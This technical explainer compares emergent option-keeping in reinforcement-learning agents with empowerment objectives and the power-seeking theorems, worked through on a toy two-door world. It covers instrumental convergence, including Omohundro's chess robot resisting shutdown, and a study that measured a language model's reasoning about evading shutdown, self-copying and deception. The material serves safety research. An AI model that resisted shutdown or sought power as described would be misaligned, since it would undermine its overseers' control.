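# Emergent option-keeping compared with empowerment objectives and power-seeking theorems

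## The three things being compared

Option-keeping means acting so that many different futures stay reachable. An artificial agent keeps its options open by staying alive, steering around traps and avoiding actions it can't reverse. Researchers have reported this behaviour in agents they had trained for other goals, such as a high game score. According to one theory, parts of which are now mathematical theorems, most of the goals an agent could have favour option-keeping. If an agent keeps its options open without being trained to, does that confirm the theory?

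Emergent option-keeping is behaviour that the power-seeking theorems lead one to expect, but the theorems and the observations concern different agents. The theorems cover ideal agents and range over all the rewards such agents could have, while the observations come from particular, imperfect agents with rewards that somebody chose. Some agents also keep their options open because their designers reward them for doing so, as with empowerment objectives.

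The theory grew out of an informal idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which is that some means are useful for almost any end. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot that will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess, although nobody gave it any interest in survival. It will also seek space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost every goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard wording, which is that attaining certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are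 likely to pursue them. An agent can therefore protect its own survival purely as a means. Bostrom also warned that this does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since a clever agent may find routes to these things that no human thought of. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals, along with self-preservation, resources and information.

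### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the relevant work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which contains everything about the past that matters for what can happen next. The agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

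The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. To add up rewards that stretch far into the future, researchers shrink the later ones by a *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39 per cent as much as the same reward on the next step. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent has no incentive to preserve future options. An *optimal policy* has the highest achievable expected discounted reward from every state. Every finite MDP has at least one, but the policy a learning algorithm has reached when training stops may fall well short of optimal.

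A *goal-conditioned agent* uses a single policy for many tasks. It receives a description of the current goal as an extra input, and its reward depends on that goal.

Designers usually write a reward to specify what they want and leave the agent to find out how to achieve it. A natural reward for a chess program is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. This reward does not include a term for keeping the pieces mobile, but the program may well learn to do so because mobile pieces help to win games. This is an example of *emergent option-keeping*, which is option-keeping in an agent whose training reward contains no term for it.

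### The two-door world

Chess is far too large to reason about exactly, so a smaller example helps. In the two-door world, an agent starts in front of two doors. The left door leads to a side room with one exit, and the right door leads to a hall with three. An agent that goes through an exit stays in the place beyond it for good and collects that place's reward at every later step. The agent can't wait in either room or return to the start, so after entering a room it must leave by an exit on its next move.

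That makes seven states: the start, the side room, the hall, the place beyond the side room (exit 1) and the three places beyond the hall (exits 2, 3 and 4). The agent's only choices are which door to take and, if it enters the hall, which of the three exits to take. The example bans waiting because the agent could otherwise settle in the hall, and a comparison of the doors would then mix up exits with resting places.

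This description leaves out rewards so that we can ask what happens when different people fill them in for different purposes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same kind of object, a "rewardless MDP", and illustrates it with a small map that has a left branch, a larger right branch and a shutdown state.

### Behaviour, objective and theorem

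Suppose an engineer puts a reward only at exit 3, trains an agent, and watches it go right. This observation is an empirical result about one agent, trained on one reward, at one stage of its training. All reports of emergent option-keeping are of this kind.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) show in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* how much the stage of training can matter. They gave the same 76 prompts to an open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in the later part of its training. The prompts probe for reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself and deceiving people. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 25.0 per cent of its responses contained such reasoning. The figure was 46.1 per cent about 200 steps into reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and 11.8 per cent in the final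 model. Testing only at step 200 would therefore suggest that reinforcement learning increases such reasoning, while testing only the final model would suggest that it reduces it. A second language model scored the responses, and at the peak another judge agreed with it on just 55 per cent of them, so the exact height of the peak is unreliable. Alparslan and colleagues also caution that a positive score shows that the reasoning appeared in the output, but does not establish that the model has a matching goal.

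Suppose the engineer puts no reward on any exit and instead rewards the agent for reaching places where its actions make the most difference to what happens next. The agent goes right again, this time because the engineer's reward directly favours it. One such objective is *empowerment*, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can send to its own later states. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) presents it as an *intrinsic reward*, one computed from the agent's own experience or abilities rather than from success at an outside task. Calculating empowerment requires only the probabilities of the world's responses to actions. The same paper describes it as a generalisation of mobility, the number of moves available, which has long been a powerful rule of thumb in puzzles and games. The comparison also includes a second built-in objective, *information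 gain*, which is the amount by which an observation reduces an agent's uncertainty about how its world works.

An agent built to keep its options open can look very much like one that picked up the habit by itself. In one experiment in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), a simulated agent lives among movable blocks and spreading lava. There is no penalty for dying, but the agent avoids it because a dead agent's actions have no effect and its empowerment vanishes. It usually leaves alone the blocks that hold the lava back. It also picks up a block and lays it across a lava stream as a bridge, and an onlooker could easily conclude that its goal was to reach the other side. It had no such goal and did not plan the bridge. At each step it moved to whichever neighbouring state had the highest empowerment score. Such an experiment supports a claim about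 design, namely what an agent with this objective does in this world. The bridge may surprise people, but the agent's general tendency to keep its options open is expected because the objective rewards it.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies empowerment in two settings, a pair of agents coupled by a tendon and a controllable flock, and reports that characteristic forms of group organisation emerge. The group organisation did emerge, but the push towards open options was in the objective from the start, so this is not emergent option-keeping in the sense defined above.

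A theorem is a different kind of claim, and it involves no trained agent. In the two-door world, we could get one by fixing the layout, considering every way of assigning the rewards, and counting how many assignments make it optimal to go right. Turner and colleagues proved that, for finite MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They also proved that doing so tends to lead to states with more POWER, their measure of how well an agent could do from a state on average over many reward functions. By "tend to", they mean a count over reward functions, obtained by swapping which states get which rewards, and not a frequency among agents that anyone has built or is likely to build. They say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect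 the main conclusions to generalise, but leave the step to learned policies to future work.

### Why resemblance is not yet confirmation

The agent with a reward at exit 3 goes right, the agent with the built-in objective goes right, and going right is optimal for most ways of filling in the rewards. These facts don't necessarily support one another, because only the last two depend on exits 2 and 4. If those exits were bricked up, the agent that wants exit 3 would still go right, since its reward is there. The agent with the built-in objective would lose its reason to prefer the hall, and the theorem's count would change because the two rooms would be alike. A person who sees only the first move therefore cannot tell whether it depends on the number of exits.

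Real cases have the same ambiguity. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, avoiding death helps both an agent trying to complete the game and an agent rewarded for satisfying its curiosity. An agent's survival could therefore result from an external reward that happens to require staying alive, an intrinsic reward, or the general tendency that the theorists study, and in some games it could result from all three.

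The theory has a gap too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's formulation combines the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that agents will in fact pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad is mainly arguing against a much stronger thesis about AI systems disempowering humanity, and the bank argument loses some of its force in a setting as simple as the two-door world. There, the reward function already contains everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and an optimal policy by definition maximizes reward.

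Thorstad objects that the model of Turner and colleagues represents neither the learning of values nor the training environment, and this objection applies even in the bare setting. The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but training does not pick rewards at random. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They argue that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions hold, but they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some rearrangements may be likelier than others. Equal counting is even less appropriate in an experiment, because the experimenter wrote the reward and can often work out directly what it favours.

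Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theory and thinks it gets something important right, but is similarly cautious about using it for prediction. The existing theorems make fairly specific assumptions about what agents want and what choices they face. In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by the power they offer without knowing something about its final goals.

The theorems are proved, so observing how agents behave can neither support nor refute them. An agent trained with a reward at exit 1 alone, for example, will learn to go left, into the room with a single exit, but this apparent counterexample doesn't refute the theorem. Observations might still support the empirical claim that ordinary training produces agents whose rewards and policies are enough like those in the theorem for its conclusion to carry over. That claim needs *bridging assumptions*, which connect a result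 about optimal policies to an agent that somebody actually trained.

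## Measuring how many options an agent keeps

The hall has three exits and the side room has one, so the hall clearly leaves more options open. Formulas become useful when exits stick, two of them lead to the same place, or the agent doesn't know how to open them. Researchers have proposed several measures for such cases. The measures agree about the two-door world as it stands, but small changes to it make them disagree, so an agent that keeps its options open by one measure may be giving them up by another.

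### Reachable states

The simplest measure is the number of states an agent can be in after a fixed number of steps. The agent has one possible next state from the side room and three from the hall. From the start, it has two possible states after one step and four after two.

Counting states is better than counting actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) pointed out in *Empowerment* that different actions can have the same result, and that a single action can have different results. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put has 3,125 possible five-step sequences of actions, but they end on only 61 different squares. Counting squares removes the duplicates but doesn't account for chance. If some mechanism throws the agent out of the hall through a random exit, whatever the agent does, it can still reach three states but can't control which one.

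### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues took their solution from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly distorted version of it. The channel's *capacity* is the most information, in bits, that the received signal can carry about the sent one. They treated the agent's next n actions as the sent signal and its own sensor reading after those actions as the received one. If the sensor registers the whole state, the empowerment of a state s is

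$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)}\big[H(S_n\mid s)-H(S_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n,s)\big]$$

Here H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about where the agent will be after n steps, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know which actions it took. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, including random ones.

If the world is deterministic, the second term is zero. *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, because the maximum comes when the agent is equally likely to end up in each of them. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 1 = 0 bits in the side room and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the hall. It is 0 bits in the hall that sends the agent through a random exit. Suppose instead that the agent leaves the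 hall by the exit it chose 80 per cent of the time, and by each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Empowerment is then 0.66 bits, less than the 1 bit of a room with two reliable exits.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that it depends on the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. The agent with a reward at exit 3 walks out of the hall the same way every time. Its actions never vary, so they carry no information, yet the hall's empowerment is still 1.58 bits. The information an agent's behaviour generates can equal empowerment but never exceed it, and in a single-minded agent it will usually be much lower, so a recording of what the agent did in a state is not enough to determine that state's empowerment.

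The definition leaves two choices to the researcher. One is the horizon n: the start of the two-door world has an empowerment of 1 bit at one step and 2 bits at two. The other is the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and the answer depends on whether one looks only at the page or also at what the reader feels. Shah and colleagues make this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent tries to control. If the agent in the hall can't tell exit 2 from exit 3, its empowerment there is 1 bit. (In worlds too large to enumerate, researchers estimate the quantity with neural networks, which adds errors of its own.)

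### POWER

Empowerment involves no goals. Turner and colleagues start from goals instead, and treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their measure needs a discount rate γ and a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions, in which every state, rooms included, has a reward. Write V\*(s) for the *optimal value* of a state: the most discounted reward an agent can expect from there on, counting the state's own reward R(s) in full. Then

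$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In this example, each state has its own independent reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. From the hall, the best plan is to take the exit with the highest reward and collect that reward forever. After the subtraction and scaling, the plan's value equals that highest reward. The highest of three independent uniform draws averages 3/4, so the hall's POWER is 3/4. The side room has only one exit, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. Both values hold at every discount rate γ. The start's POWER does depend on γ, because the agent passes through a room before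 it settles. It is 2/3 when γ is near 0, where only the two rooms' own rewards matter, and 4/5 when γ is near 1, where only the four exits' rewards matter.

The best of k uniform draws averages k/(k+1), so extra exits soon add little to POWER. Going from 3 exits to 30 raises POWER from 0.75 to 0.97, while empowerment more than triples, from 1.58 bits to 4.91. Both measures rank the larger room higher, but they would give an agent very different incentives to seek the extra exits.

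A POWER score is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution 𝒟 over reward functions used to compute it. If 𝒟 puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 at exit 1 and 0 elsewhere, the side room has a POWER of 1 and the hall has 0. Turner and colleagues note that a suitable distribution can give maximal POWER even to a state in which the agent is permanently shut down. Their theorems avoid this problem by comparing many distributions at once.

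POWER also changes little when the agent makes a move it can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The choice of door matters because the agent can't go back. Short-horizon empowerment is much more sensitive to local position. It can differ a good deal between the middle of a room and a corner, even if the agent could easily walk back from the corner.

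### Agents that can't find optimal policies

V\* assumes an agent that always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that this can give strange results. There is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version, in which a function *pol* takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that this agent would actually follow, informally the best one it knows:

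$$\text{POWER}^{pol}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{pol(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\big]$$

where s′ is the state the agent moves to next, and the average covers the reward functions as well as any chance in the agent's actions and the world. (At γ = 1 the formula becomes a limit.) If *pol* always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

In one example, an agent has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. From the start, half of them lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. From the left state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, another action leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. A perfect planner has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three final states instead of two. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost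 certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach two final states from the left and only one from the right. With uniform rewards, the start's score is 1/2 for an agent acting at random, 3/4 for one that knows everything except the rare actions, and 5/6 for the perfect planner.

In the two-door world, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 in both the hall and the side room, and so does an agent that has learned to open only exit 2. The hall's extra exits don't raise either agent's score, so they would give an agent early in training no reason to prefer the right-hand door, even though the hall's ordinary POWER is 3/4 throughout training.

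### Attaining goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed a measure of how much power people have, for use by an AI system whose job would be to protect that power. It works equally well for an artificial agent. A goal g is a set of states in which it counts as attained. For each goal, the *capability* C is the discounted probability that the agent would attain the goal if it were pursuing it:

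$$C_g(s)=1 \text{ if } s\in g,\qquad C_g(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]\text{ otherwise}$$

with C = 0 in a final state outside g. *Individual power* then combines the capabilities:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms. For instance, adding an unreachable goal should not change an agent's power, and powers in two unconnected situations should add up. Another axiom makes two certain outcomes worth more than two coin tosses, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2. An agent that can attain any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k bits, and they argue that an agent should have a power of −log₂ k if nature picks one of k outcomes at random, which requires ζ = 2.

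The table compares five rooms, with the exits as goals, independent and uniform rewards, and a γ_h close enough to 1 to ignore. Heitzig and Potham normally count the current room as an attained goal too, which keeps the score from going negative. They drop this requirement when comparing their measure with empowerment, and the table omits it too.

| Room | Reachable states | One-step empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
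|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side room, one exit | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Room with two reliable exits | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Hall whose exits misfire 20% of the time | 3 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Hall as built | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Hall that throws the agent out at random | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.58 |

The misfiring hall scores higher than the room with two reliable exits on reachable states and, very narrowly, on POWER. It scores lower on empowerment and on individual power. A misfire lowers the score less under POWER because the agent still ends up somewhere, and that place usually gives some reward. But if the agent's goal is one particular exit, a misfire is a failure.

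The capabilities are calculated from a model of the agent's actual behaviour, so its mistakes count as much as faulty doors do. At ζ = 2, the hall beats the side room only if 3C² > 1, where C is the probability that the agent gets the exit it wants. This requires C to be above about 58 per cent, so more exits can be worse for an agent that chooses badly. Heitzig and Potham analyse an agent that makes more errors as the number of options grows, with a parameter β for how strongly it favours the right one. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2, whereas a designer who maximized empowerment would keep adding options without limit.

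### End states and whole paths

Empowerment as defined above depends only on where the agent is after exactly n steps. Turner and colleagues criticize it for this, describing a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd and so never converges as the horizon grows. For example, suppose a hall has three exits, each leading to a different courtyard, and the only way out of a courtyard is back into the hall. Starting in the hall, the agent can be in any of three places after one step, which gives 1.58 bits. After two steps it must be in the hall again, which gives 0 bits, and the values keep alternating as n grows. POWER avoids this problem because it adds up discounted reward over the whole future. With uniform rewards, the hall's POWER falls smoothly from 3/4 when γ is near 0 to 5/8 when γ is near 1, because a far-sighted agent also takes into account the half of its time that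 it must spend in the hall.

Their other complaint is that empowerment can miss control over what happens along the way. Imagine two corridors that lead to two courtyards, where the agent stays for good. In one building each corridor leads to its own courtyard, and in the other each corridor leads to both. The agent can be in either of two corridors after one step and either of two courtyards after two, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings. But only in the second building can it pick the better corridor and then, separately, the better courtyard. POWER registers the difference. At γ = 0.5 and uniform rewards it is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second. (As γ approaches 1 the gap closes, because only the courtyard matters then.)

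These cases count against one definition of empowerment, but not against the general idea. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that the definition could use the whole sequence of sensor readings instead of only the final one. Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment can be adjusted in such ways, though they still consider POWER better suited to MDPs. Measured over whole paths, empowerment is 1 bit in the first building and 2 bits in the second, and in the revolving hall it grows by 1.58 bits with every round trip instead of alternating between two values.

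The path version needs some care once the agent can react to what it sees. Its later actions then depend on earlier states, and ordinary mutual information would mix the agent's influence on the world with the world's influence on the agent. *Directed information* counts only the influence that runs from actions to later states:

$$I(A\to S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

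*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces this version of empowerment from Capdepuy (2011) to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel and colleagues, 2025), which made the observation and action windows adjustable. Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react would make little difference in most cases, but *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where it makes a large difference. If an agent in the middle of this world follows a fixed plan, its risk of being reset grows rapidly with the plan's length, so empowerment over fixed plans is highest inside a corridor in one corner. If the agent can check its position before each step, empowerment is highest in the middle, so two measures that are both called empowerment can favor different places.

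### From attainment to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how individual power and the path version of empowerment fit together. Their setting is a robot that assists a person whose goal it doesn't know, but the inequalities hold for any agent that might have one of N goals. The link between the two measures is *goal revelation*, the information that an agent's path ξ through the states gives an onlooker about its goal G. They showed that

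$$B(s)\;\le\;I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

B is a minimum number of bits calculated from individual power. If an agent reliably attains whatever goal it has, an onlooker can guess the goal by checking which one the path satisfied. Fano's inequality, which relates the accuracy of a guess to the information behind it, converts the agent's success rate into this minimum. This step assumes that no path satisfies two goals and that all N goals are equally likely. The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect the path only through the agent's actions. The last one holds because empowerment is a maximum over many possible behaviours, including the agent's actual behaviour.

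In the hall, all four quantities are 1.58 bits when the three exits are the possible goals and the agent takes the exit it wants. In the misfiring hall, all four are 0.66 bits if ζ = 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. The quantities in the chain are therefore equal in symmetrical rooms, but elsewhere they can differ by any amount. An agent that ignores its goal and picks exits at random in the ordinary hall generates 1.58 bits of influence, but its choices reveal nothing about its goal.

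A more worrying example involves four rooms that a person might want to enter and seven switches that matter to nobody. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work. Over three steps, working switches give the person 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, because at each step the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait. Working doors give only log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, because the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore make the switches work, and the person could attain none of the four goals, although working doors would have let them attain any of the four.

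POWER can have this problem too. If every arrangement of the switches is a separate state with its own independent uniform reward, a far-sighted agent can choose among 128 arrangements and has a POWER of 0.99, compared with 0.83 with the doors. To get the sensible answer, someone has to choose a distribution that puts reward on the rooms and not on the switches. Individual power similarly depends on the list of goals.

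Revelation can also be high without any attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider two goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails without revealing anything about the goal. They then swap the wires so that each choice delivers the other outcome. The path reveals 0.9 bits about the goal in both cases, but the swap reduces the chance of success from 90 per cent to zero. Swapping the wires doesn't change empowerment or ordinary POWER either, since an optimal policy takes the new wiring into account, but it does change suboptimal POWER. If each handle in the hall opened the next exit along and the agent didn't know, its score there would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, below that of the side room.

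These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random one-step environments. Each had 50 states, in which 8 actions led with random probabilities to 5 outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they had to. The scores were also correlated. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 between empowerment and revelation and 0.58 between empowerment and B. But the highest-scoring state was the same for empowerment and revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments, and for revelation and B in 41.8 per cent.

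That is far above the 2 per cent expected by chance with 50 states. The misses were mostly close, and the state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. Someone who wants a good state can probably use any of the three scores in environments like these, but whether an agent went to the state with the most options depends on the score used. Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. The simulations did not include POWER, so they give no figure for how often it would agree with empowerment.

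Their second lower bound on revelation is useful to anyone with records of a goal-conditioned agent, because it depends only on how often the agent satisfies the goal it was pursuing and on how many goals a typical path satisfies. It holds even when goals overlap. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent at the start of the two-door world to reach one of the four exits, chosen at random, and the agent reaches the right one 90 per cent of the time. A path chosen without regard to the goal would be right 25 per cent of the time. These rates imply at least 1.37 bits of revelation out of a possible 2. An agent that avoided the requested exit would also get a positive score, so the experimenter has to check that the success rate is above chance.

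### Choosing a measure

A test of the power-seeking theorems should use POWER, the quantity the theorems are about. The experimenter has to report the reward distribution and discount rate along with the result. An increase in POWER is only part of such a test, because the route to a state with more POWER is not always optimal.

The natural measure for an agent trained on an empowerment reward is the version of empowerment used in that reward, with the same horizon and sensor. On a different version, the agent may score poorly at something it wasn't trained to do. In a small deterministic world, counting reachable states is good enough, and readers can check the count themselves.

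To measure what a particular agent could achieve from its position, researchers can use suboptimal POWER or individual power, which account for the agent's own limitations. Both require knowing what the agent would do if it had other goals. Experimenters can find this out for a goal-conditioned agent by giving it those goals and observing what it does, but they can't do this with an agent trained on a single reward. The agent trained for exit 3 goes there whatever reward is later used to evaluate it, so its suboptimal POWER is 1/2 in both the hall and the side room. Researchers can still measure how many options such an agent's position would offer to a more flexible agent, but they shouldn't describe these as options that the agent itself has.

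Many reports of option-keeping concern agents of this single-reward type, and a phrase like "it kept its options open" doesn't specify which of the table's four measures the researchers used. An agent that chose the misfiring hall over the room with two reliable exits would keep more options by two of those measures and fewer by the other two. Reports should therefore name the measure, and also give the horizon and sensor for empowerment or the list of goals for individual power. Researchers should choose all of these before they look at the agent's behaviour, because with four measures and a free choice of horizon, they could probably find some version by which almost any agent looks like an option-keeper.

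## Working out what the power-seeking theorems predict

The theorems compare actions by the futures they make available, which means writing each future in a form that a reward function can score. Turner and colleagues do this by recording how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the agent follows a policy π from state s, its *visit distribution* is

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf e_{s_t}\big]$$

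Here **e** is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state. An agent that goes right and leaves by exit 3 spends one step at the start, one in the hall and the rest beyond exit 3. Its visit distribution has 1 for the start, γ for the hall, γ²/(1−γ) for exit 3 and 0 elsewhere. At γ = 0.9, the nonzero entries are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward.

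The layout of the world determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function determines only which of them scores highest. The two-door world has four from the starting state, one through the left door and three through the right. Turner and colleagues call a possible future *dominated* if no reward function makes it the single best choice. For example, if the hall had a fourth door that sent the agent to exit 2 or exit 3 at random, that future would be dominated, because the better of the two exits is always at least as good as the gamble.

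### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most of them" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues group them into *orbits*. A reward function's orbit contains every reward function obtained from it by swapping which states get which rewards. If the original gives a reward of 1 at exit 3 and nothing elsewhere, its orbit has seven members, one for each state that could hold the reward. Going right is the only optimal choice for four of them, those with the reward in the hall or at exits 2, 3 or 4. Going left is the only optimal choice for two, those with the reward in the side room or at exit 1. In the remaining one, the reward is at the start, so the agent collects it before choosing and either door is optimal.

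An action a is then optimal over a′ for most reward functions if, in every orbit,

$$\#\{R' : a \text{ beats } a'\}\;\ge\;\#\{R' : a' \text{ beats } a\}$$

Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the inequality. The inequality must hold in every orbit, so it doesn't matter which orbits are more common in practice. However, the result depends on counting every member of an orbit equally.

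The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions. If the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed, swapping states doesn't change the distribution, so its orbit has only one member. The claim about "most" members then becomes an ordinary comparison of probabilities. With uniform rewards in the two-door world, the right door is optimal about 50 per cent of the time when γ is near 0, 67.5 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 75 per cent when γ is near 1.

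The 75 per cent is easiest to see with a single reward placed at one of the four exits. Three of the four placements make the right door optimal, and the fourth makes the left door optimal. The fourth case doesn't contradict the 75 per cent, because the calculation already includes it.

### The swap argument

The proof swaps rewards between states to turn a reward function that makes the left door optimal into one that makes the right door optimal. Suppose exits 1 to 4 give rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, and the rooms give none. The left door is optimal. Now swap the rewards of exits 1 and 2, and those of the side room and the hall. The agent can then get 10 by going right and leaving by exit 2, but only 5 by going left.

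The swap turns any reward function that strictly favours the left door into one that favours the right. It gives the route through exit 2 the left door's old value, and gives the left door that route's old, lower value. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can't become the same one after a swap. Each reward function that favours the left door is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left.

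The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. If exit 3 has a reward of 10 and the others have less, the same swap doesn't change exit 3's reward, so the right door stays optimal. Because of these unpaired cases, the right door is optimal more often than the left.

### A result for every discount rate

Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues generalises this argument. Take a state with two actions, a and a′, and suppose that some swap of states turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one that is available after a. The futures beyond a then contain a copy of the futures beyond a′. Two conclusions follow, and each needs a further condition:

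- If the agent can't return to the present state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions now, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, again for most distributions.

Both conclusions hold for every γ from 0 to 1. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the reverse inequalities fail if *a* also allows a future that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best under some reward function.

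The two-door world meets all these conditions. The swap above copies the single left-hand future into the hall, with exits 3 and 4 left over. The agent can't go back to the start, and the doors are the only ways in. The right door therefore tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER, however patient the agent is.

The futures must also match in timing, so a small delay can stop the proposition from applying. If a corridor separates the right door from the hall, the agent reaches exits 2, 3 and 4 one step later. No swap can then turn "side room, then exit 1" into a future on the right, because every future on the right takes longer. An agent that gets a reward of 0.6 at exit 1 and 1 at exit 3 goes left whenever γ is below 0.6.

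### A result for patient agents

A second group of results concerns only where the agent spends its time in the long run. A *recurrent state distribution* gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the limit of infinitely many steps. From the start of the two-door world there are four such distributions, one for each exit, and the corridor doesn't change them. A policy is *average-optimal* if it gets the highest possible average reward per step.

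Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′. It requires that a swap of states turn every pattern in D′ into one in D, and that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Without the second condition, moving reward from D′ into D might also make a third pattern better than both. When both conditions hold, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in D as in D′ for most distributions over reward functions. Exits 2, 3 and 4 contain three separate copies of exit 1, so the theorem applies to the two-door world with or without the corridor. Only the exits affect the long-run average, and the full count for the single movable reward is three for the right door, one for the left and three ties.

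Corollary 6.14 compares ending up in one particular place where an agent can stay forever with ending up anywhere else. If there is a second such place, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up somewhere other than the first, for most distributions. If there is a third, this tendency is strict rather than a possible tie. In the two-door world, this means that agents tend not to end up at exit 1, but the same is true of exit 3, so the corollary doesn't predict a preference for the hall.

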